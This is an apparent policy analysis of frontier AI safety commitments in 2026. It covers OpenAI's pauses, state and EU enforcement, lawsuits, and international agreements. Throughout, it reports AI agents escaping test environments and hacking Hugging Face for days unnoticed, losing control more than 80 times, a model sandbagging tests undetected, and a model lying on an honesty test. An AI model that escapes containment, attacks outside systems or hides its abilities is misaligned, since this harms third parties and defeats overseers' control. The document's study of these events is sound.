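While the Preparedness Framework was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. September's events show the method's usefulness and its weakness. The safety case rested on a false assumption, but because OpenAI had written the assumption down, it could see at once that its argument for continuing had failed.

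OpenAI described its newer rules in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now trains research models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to escape. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also stops the output of frontier research models if Control Room becomes unavailable, a sensible precaution after a failed shutdown. The 35 seconds start only when a person or system gives the order, so they are not directly comparable with September's two and a half hours.

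### Why did OpenAI pause?

If a company pauses work to comply with its framework, the pause should begin when a model crosses a threshold and apply to that model. The restrictions of August 7 fit this description well. OpenAI announced them within a day of its finding and cited the framework as the reason. It applied the stricter security controls to other highly capable models too, but paused only work involving Astra.

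The two-week pause fits the Preparedness Framework less well. OpenAI attributed its slowdown to both the break-in and Astra's abilities, but it later wrote that the pause came "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" and was meant to strengthen its training systems. The pause also covered models other than Astra. It may have begun before August 6, when OpenAI first suspected that Astra was Critical, but neither post gives its dates.

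The September pause was almost certainly a response to an incident, since no model had newly crossed a threshold and OpenAI named the network failure as its reason. When safeguards fail, the framework requires the company only to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. In this respect, OpenAI did more than it had promised by stopping its most capable models for eleven days.

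Outside pressure probably also contributed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that AI companies were under growing scrutiny because their models had escaped from tests. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and another accident could have frightened investors. California did not sue the company until November, so the lawsuit cannot have prompted the pauses, though fear of one might have.

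OpenAI's pauses seem to have resulted partly from what it saw in its own models, and not only from outside pressure. Anthropic faced much of the same scrutiny and was also heading for a stock market listing, but it did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had by contrast said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". This comparison is only suggestive, because two companies make a very small sample.

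Internal records could better distinguish between these explanations. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended a pause before the break-in became known, that would suggest the framework prompted it. It would also help to know whether OpenAI set its conditions for resuming in advance, and whether it resumed because it had met them or because it no longer wanted to wait. Drafts that discussed regulators or investors more than technical risk would suggest that outside pressure led to the pause.

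AI self-improvement may provide another test of the framework. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, as High in that category. The next threshold, Critical, carries the same duty to halt. If OpenAI halted at that point without a recent security failure, it would be much better evidence that the framework can restrain the company.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This looks more like an application of the framework than either pause does, because OpenAI withheld a particular model for failing to meet a release standard. But the decision came during the September pause, when releasing a model with known safety problems would have been especially embarrassing. OpenAI may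 also have lost little by waiting, since a successor was ready about seven weeks later.

### What the pauses cost

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and neither stopped all of OpenAI's work. The company wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no sum. It estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it. This figure is unrelated to the 20% promised in 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may also interrupt customers' legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

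A high cost would suggest that OpenAI acted differently than it otherwise would have. But OpenAI would have had to repair its systems after the break-in anyway, so only part of the cost could be due to its promises. OpenAI also benefits from describing its restraint as expensive.

By December OpenAI was arguing for common rules, saying that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which the company proposed that all developers be required to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of agreed limits. The post did not specify where the first limit would lie or how a developer would pass it. OpenAI's experience shows that a company can stop for a few weeks on its own and remain among the leaders, but it provides little evidence about the pause that Anthropic's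 leaders feared, which might have lasted years.

### Four embedded assessors

Nearly everything known about the pauses comes from OpenAI. In mid-November 2026, it took a step towards changing that by announcing, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. This went well beyond the framework, under which OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators only if it judged that a model warranted deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

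The assessors publish independently, but each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The company can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Redaction may be a serious limit, as it was when METR assessed Anthropic. The agreed scope could matter as much, because an assessor who studies only a model's behaviour can find a dangerous flaw but cannot tell the public whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended a halt or the chief executive overruled it.

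## Laws that enforce companies' published safety promises

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own safety frameworks, and at first nobody else could penalise them for breaking one. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Consumer-protection agencies can treat a false safety claim as deception, even if no law required the company to make the claim. Since August 2026, European regulators have been able to fine companies that fail to meet the legal obligations covered by the EU's Code of Practice.

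### State laws

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. In its framework, each company must explain how it sets capability thresholds, assesses catastrophic risks, chooses safeguards, protects its model weights and uses outside assessors. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

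Once a company has published its framework, breaking it is itself an offence. The fine, up to $1 million, depends on the severity of the violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Only the attorney general can sue. A company may change its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. Fortune (2026) reports that companies must generally tell the state within 15 days if unauthorised access to a model or loss of control over it causes injury or damage. They have 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

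Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to another analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They also removed a duty to publish risk assessments of models used only internally. Companies now send the state confidential summaries instead. The removal matters a good deal because much of OpenAI's trouble in 2026 involved models it had not released.

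New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

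Under SB 53, the state has to discover a breach itself or rely on whistleblowers. The audits address this weakness, but an auditor who checks a company against a vague framework will probably find that it complied.

### False safety claims

American consumer-protection law bans deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. If a company falsely tells the public that it constantly monitors its models, the claim may be illegal whether it appeared in a compliance document, a blog post or a voluntary framework.

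Laws against deceptive business practices cover more promises than SB 53, but proving deception is harder than proving a breach. Vague promises are hard to prove false, and a company has not lied if it sincerely made a promise and later withdrew it in public, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban, usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company then breaks it.

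The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law, but Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

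State officials have used similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident and warned that the company might have violated consumer-protection law (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)).

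### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Meta therefore must show its compliance with the Act another way.

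Mistral signed the code although it never published the framework it had promised at Seoul. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models and does not require signatories to publish their frameworks in full, so Mistral could have satisfied the code, or had no duty under that chapter, while still breaking its Seoul promise.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, while California can seek up to $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

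The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the exemption covers these tests. If they are right, the Act's penalties, the strongest anywhere, would not apply to the most serious incidents so far.

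### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul signatories, accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Midas said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

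OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said these safeguards were necessary only if a model with High cyber abilities could also work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

OpenAI's defence is weak because it clarified the rule only as it released the model that the rule might have restricted. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article setting out Midas's case, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler all thought the original text was clear.

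A court might still accept OpenAI's reading, since SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. The law's good-faith exception would help the company less, because it covers statements that turn out to be misleading, and failing to follow a framework is a separate violation.

Midas made a similar complaint about Google that month. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities". On February 12 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told Midas that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, then said it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which would mean users had a new frontier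 model for seven days while Google cited tests of the old one. This is plausible, but Google has not confirmed it.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation of OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the complaint is not known to have led to a penalty.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under SB 53. It also serves as the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

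That September, Midas accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times during the year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that the new document sorts risks into tiers from one to three. OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, though it had rated all three under its Preparedness Framework, which covers only some of the same risks. OpenAI responded that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through its safety reports and frameworks.

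| Risk | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | Coverage in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Threshold for AI self-improvement only |
| Harmful manipulation | None yet | No longer tracked |

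It is unclear whether OpenAI broke its promise, because in the document it commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and never explicitly promises to publish them. For cyberattacks, the omission hardly matters, because readers can infer the tier. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under the Preparedness Framework, and it defines Tier 3 in almost the same words as Critical.

Midas has a better case on loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and that it publishes "details of these assessments" when it launches a model. SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments under their frameworks. OpenAI did report some relevant evidence, including that Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected. One mark of a Tier 2 model is the ability to reliably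 evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. But OpenAI did not say whether it thought Astra had reached that tier, and readers cannot work it out from a Preparedness rating because none exists for this risk.

### California's lawsuit

California has taken legal action against OpenAI, but over the Hugging Face break-in. By the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served the company with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued OpenAI on November 16.

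The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew, or should have known, could not contain them. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state argues that OpenAI had meanwhile assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight.

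The caption of the complaint cites two older laws, not SB 53. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other allows public officials to sue to end a public nuisance, meaning a danger or disturbance that affects a whole community. The state did not need SB 53 to bring the case, but SB 53 could play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice.

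One allegation comes close to the central offence in SB 53. The state says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and argues that this made the company's public assurances misleading. There are at least two practical reasons to prefer the older laws. They let the state ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, while SB 53's penalty is a fine. And OpenAI's binding framework may not cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which ran on experimental models, because it applies mainly to models the company has deployed externally, with a limited exception for internal models that might circumvent oversight.

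Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI told reporters the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI also said it would keep working with the attorney general's office. OpenAI is right that it is not the only company whose agents have escaped, but that doesn't answer the charge that it misled the public.

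The investigation has shown both the value and the limits of legal powers. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. But the state accuses the company of refusing to describe all the incidents it knew about. The state's complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even a state with subpoena powers has struggled to get the information an outsider would need to judge compliance.

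### Do companies promise less when promises bind them?

If companies can be fined only for breaking the safety promises they write down, SB 53 gives them a reason to write down as few as possible, and especially to avoid precise ones.

Precise safety promises are risky for the companies that make them, as an episode at xAI shows. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Anyone could see the apparent breach because xAI had given a number. Midas would have had little basis for a complaint if xAI had promised only to "take honesty into account".

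There is good evidence that companies have put less demanding promises in their binding documents than in their voluntary ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its "voluntary safety policy". Gallagher calls the compliance document "significantly thinner" and says it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them.

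OpenAI made the same division five months later. Its most demanding promise, an explicit duty to halt development of a Critical model, is in the Preparedness Framework, which SB 53 does not clearly cover. The binding document does not repeat that duty. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable. The binding document also assigns no particular safeguards to any tier.

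The law is probably not the only cause of weak or weakened commitments. Before SB 53 took effect, Stelling and colleagues found commitments that seemed to have weakened without clear justification. They also found that companies could have promised much more. On risk governance, the median framework scored 20%, while one that combined the best practices of all twelve frameworks would have scored 75%. Anthropic did not include legal liability among the reasons it gave for dropping its pause pledge.

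Minimum requirements can also make companies promise more. OpenAI's binding document covers harmful manipulation, which the company had stopped tracking under the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. It also covers loss of control more broadly than before. The EU code requires signatories to address both risks. OpenAI's entries on them are tentative, but without them Midas could not have accused the company of failing to report on loss of control. So far, binding rules seem to have made OpenAI's promises cover more risks in less depth.

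Supporters of SB 53 also argue that publication makes companies less likely to backslide. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, said it ensures that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (Wu (2025), in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). This improves on the voluntary system, in which Zhu found that companies often failed to describe their changes clearly. But the law only requires companies to give a reason for a change, even if the reason is poor. It also doesn't stop a company from quietly weakening a voluntary document kept separate from its binding framework.

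Stricter minimum contents would help more, though legislators might choose them badly. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that SB 53's flexibility is a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical rules, but objects to leaving the job to the companies. She points to American accounting, where a specialist nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would decide what results it wanted and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. These bodies could update their rules faster than a legislature, which would meet much of Ball's objection. They would need protection from the companies they regulate, since a developer that could choose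 its own regulator would be tempted to choose the most lenient one.

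## Commitments between governments on AI

Governments have so far made three kinds of commitments to one another on AI: summit declarations with no legal force, a treaty that has not taken effect, and brief understandings between the United States and China. Few of these commitments are precise enough for an outsider to judge whether a government has kept them, and nobody can fine a government that breaks one, as a regulator can fine a company.

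### The summit declarations

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three.

| Summit | What governments agreed to do | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Identify the risks of frontier AI together, study them and develop national policies to match | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU |
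| Seoul, May 2024 | Cooperate on safety research and work out when a model's risks become severe | 27 countries and the EU, but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive, safe and sustainable | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the US or UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Widen access to AI and share tools and good practice voluntarily | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China |

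The Bletchley Declaration contains the most direct warning about danger. Its signatories accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But they placed most of the responsibility on developers and asked governments mainly to cooperate, so it would have been quite difficult for a government to breach the declaration.

The United States and Britain refused to sign at Paris for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain's refusal therefore was not a sign of less concern about the risks. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, though the head of its delegation rejected global governance of AI at that summit.

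The number of signatories rose at Paris and New Delhi, where the declarations committed them to less on safety. Downs and colleagues would expect this, since shallow agreements are easier to join, but the rise may also reflect the larger size of those two summits.

Governments made their most precise promise in Seoul, where ministers aimed to prepare proposals on thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit. The Paris statement contained no thresholds. The only thresholds were those that companies set for themselves under their own Seoul pledges.

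Other promises had more visible results. Britain and the United States announced national AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of such bodies. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and by mid-2025 the network had run three joint testing exercises. The *International AI Safety Report* also came out of the Bletchley summit.

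Britain would probably have had an institute of some kind even without the summit, since it had set up a taskforce on frontier models months earlier. The summits more likely made a difference to the network and the shared report, because these required several governments to act together and the summits gave them an occasion to do so.

These gains are also easy to reverse. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both still test models, but no declaration gives them the right to do so. Google gave the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public.

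### The first binding AI treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

A state that joins must ensure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights and don't undermine democratic institutions. It must adopt measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to challenge its decisions, and must have somewhere to complain.

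The convention also has a chapter on risk, which requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent, mitigate and record the risks of AI systems. Where appropriate, states must require testing before a system's first use. They must also assess whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium, but they are not required to impose one.

Most of these duties set an aim but let each state choose how to meet it and adjust its measures to the likelihood and severity of the harm. Two countries could therefore both comply while having very different laws. The treaty contains no capability thresholds and no duty to pause development, so it would do less about the catastrophic risks that company safety frameworks address than its binding status suggests.

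### Companies, armies and laboratories

For companies not acting on a government's behalf, each state can either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists three declarations on how signatories will address companies under the convention. Norway will apply the obligations to companies. Ukraine chose other measures and did not specify them. The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024, before the convention opened for signature. The treaty therefore requires almost nothing new of companies in the EU, although it may make the AI Act a little harder to weaken. The other 18 signatories,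 including the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, have yet to declare a choice.

The convention has wide exemptions. A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. No outside body can rule on whether a state has applied the security exemption too broadly.

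The treaty also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because of that exception, the treaty would probably apply if a company's agents escaped from a test and reached people's private data, but lawyers dispute whether the AI Act would.

### Monitoring the convention

Each party must set up independent domestic oversight. It must also report to a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the states that have joined, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text, hold public hearings and help settle disputes amicably. It has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties.

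In practice, national watchdogs, courts, journalists and the people affected would have to find the breaches. This may work fairly well for the harms the treaty mainly addresses, since someone who wrongly loses a benefit because of an algorithm has a strong reason to complain. It would work much worse for a dangerous model inside a company, where the potential victims don't know that anything is wrong.

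The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it takes effect on the first day of the following month. By June 15, 2026, it had 21 signatories, 15 of them members. The EU ratified on May 15, but this counts only towards the five because the EU is not a Council of Europe member.

In late October, the Treaty Database still listed the EU as the only party to have ratified. Even if other states ratified in November, the three-month wait means the convention cannot have been in force in early December, so nobody can judge compliance yet. If four more states, including three members, had ratified on December 5, the convention would take effect on April 1, 2027, and their first reports could arrive as late as spring 2029.

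The United States signed the treaty under President Biden but is unlikely to ratify it soon. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Trump opposed global regulation of AI at a summit in Shenzhen in November.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was already American policy, so the commitment required no change from the United States. It went further for China, which had not made the promise so clearly before.

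The next agreements came when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes one item on AI. The two countries would set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

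The White House announced nearly the same terms, with small differences in wording. As quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American version refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and schedules the next exchange "by" November rather than in November. Neither text defines an incident, and a disagreement over the definition would be serious. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the two governments have also not said who will staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

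It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports plans to share testing methods. But the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no session of the dialogue. Five days later, on November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month.

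The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is even less substantial, and is known mainly from an interview Bessent gave to CNBC on November 20, the day after the leaders met. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first would restrict a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

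The Chinese account supports neither version. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 杨 and 王 (2026) write that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. They present this as Xi's own position and do not mention military decisions. China may well have agreed to more in private, but there is no public joint text to settle any later disagreement about what the two governments promised.

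### Who could detect a breach?

| Promise | What a breach would look like | Who could detect it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | A machine has authority to order a launch | Insiders who leak it, or foreign intelligence agencies |
| Warnings about AI incidents | A government knows of a serious incident and stays silent | The other government, if the incident reaches its networks or becomes public |
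| Dialogue in November 2026 | No meeting takes place | Anyone, provided the governments announce their meetings |
| Human involvement in military decisions | An AI system starts a major operation unaided | Insiders or intelligence agencies; the country attacked could rarely tell |

Compliance with the two military commitments would be hard to verify even with good intelligence, because "human control" can mean very little. For example, an officer who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is technically involved. The nuclear commitment also leaves out AI that helps detect an incoming attack, although a false alarm from such a system could lead a human to order a nuclear strike.

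The nuclear promise is still fairly believable, because hardly any leader would want to hand over the decision to launch. With conventional weapons, however, a drone that waits for human permission is slower than one that does not, and it is useless if the enemy jams its radio link. Each side therefore has a reason to cheat, and neither can show that it isn't cheating. Downs and colleagues expect a promise without enforcement to fail under these conditions.

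The main problem with the incident channel may be that a government can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI itself learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. California's law requires companies to report some incidents, but to the state, not to the federal officials who would presumably alert Beijing.

### Are such thin agreements worth having?

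Supporters of the US–China agreements mostly value the contact itself. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thinks that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make the relationship more durable than personal diplomacy between two leaders can (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Durability matters because the two governments' first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, were not followed by a second round before Biden left office.

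The channel could also produce evidence. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a commentary from an outlet linked to Chinese state television, argues that without incident reports nobody can build a record of cases or learn how the risks are changing. It acknowledges that the two sides still have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one of them fails to report.

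Sceptics doubt that the two rivals will fill those gaps. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so much for global competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult. Bessent expressed both aims in his CNBC interview, praising the military understanding but also saying that America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was to stay ahead. In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

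A vague channel might even fail when it is needed. EconoTimes summarises an argument by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries share no criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no understanding of how to respond. A technical accident could then look like an attack. This is a strong reason to define the terms but a weak argument against having the channel, because the same accident would be at least as easy to misread without one.

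The case for the incident channel is stronger than that for the military pledge. If an American AI agent escapes and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, both governments benefit from a quick explanation, and the country that sends the warning gives up little. Governments will be more tempted to stay silent when an incident is embarrassing and has not yet crossed a border, so the channel will probably carry fewer reports of near misses than of accidents that the other side would soon have noticed.

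Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, objects that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods would be a start, though China's summary of the September agreement does not mention it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests beginning by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and warns that distrust could hinder even that exchange. If American and Chinese testers published results on the same model, as members of the safety institutes' network have done, outsiders could at least check those results.

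## What older treaties show about compliance

Agreements between governments on AI are too new to have much of a record. Treaties on trade, human rights, pollution and weapons go back decades, so researchers have been able to study whether states kept them and what effect they had. The average results are disappointing, but some treaties did much better than others, and the reasons for the difference help in judging what an AI treaty could do.

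### How well the average treaty works

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the broadest statistical study in 2022, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman says in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders) that they searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. Poirier says in *Do International Treaties Work?* (Nautilus) that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to pool, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

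The studies measured different things, from trade flows to child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. Researchers usually want a Z of about 2 before they rule out chance.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as fines or expulsion, was the only one of four design features associated with better results. The other three were procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

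The result on enforcement fits the view of Downs and colleagues that deep promises need enforcement. It is also discouraging for AI agreements that rely on reports and discussion, such as the Council of Europe's convention. But there are several reasons not to apply these averages directly to AI.

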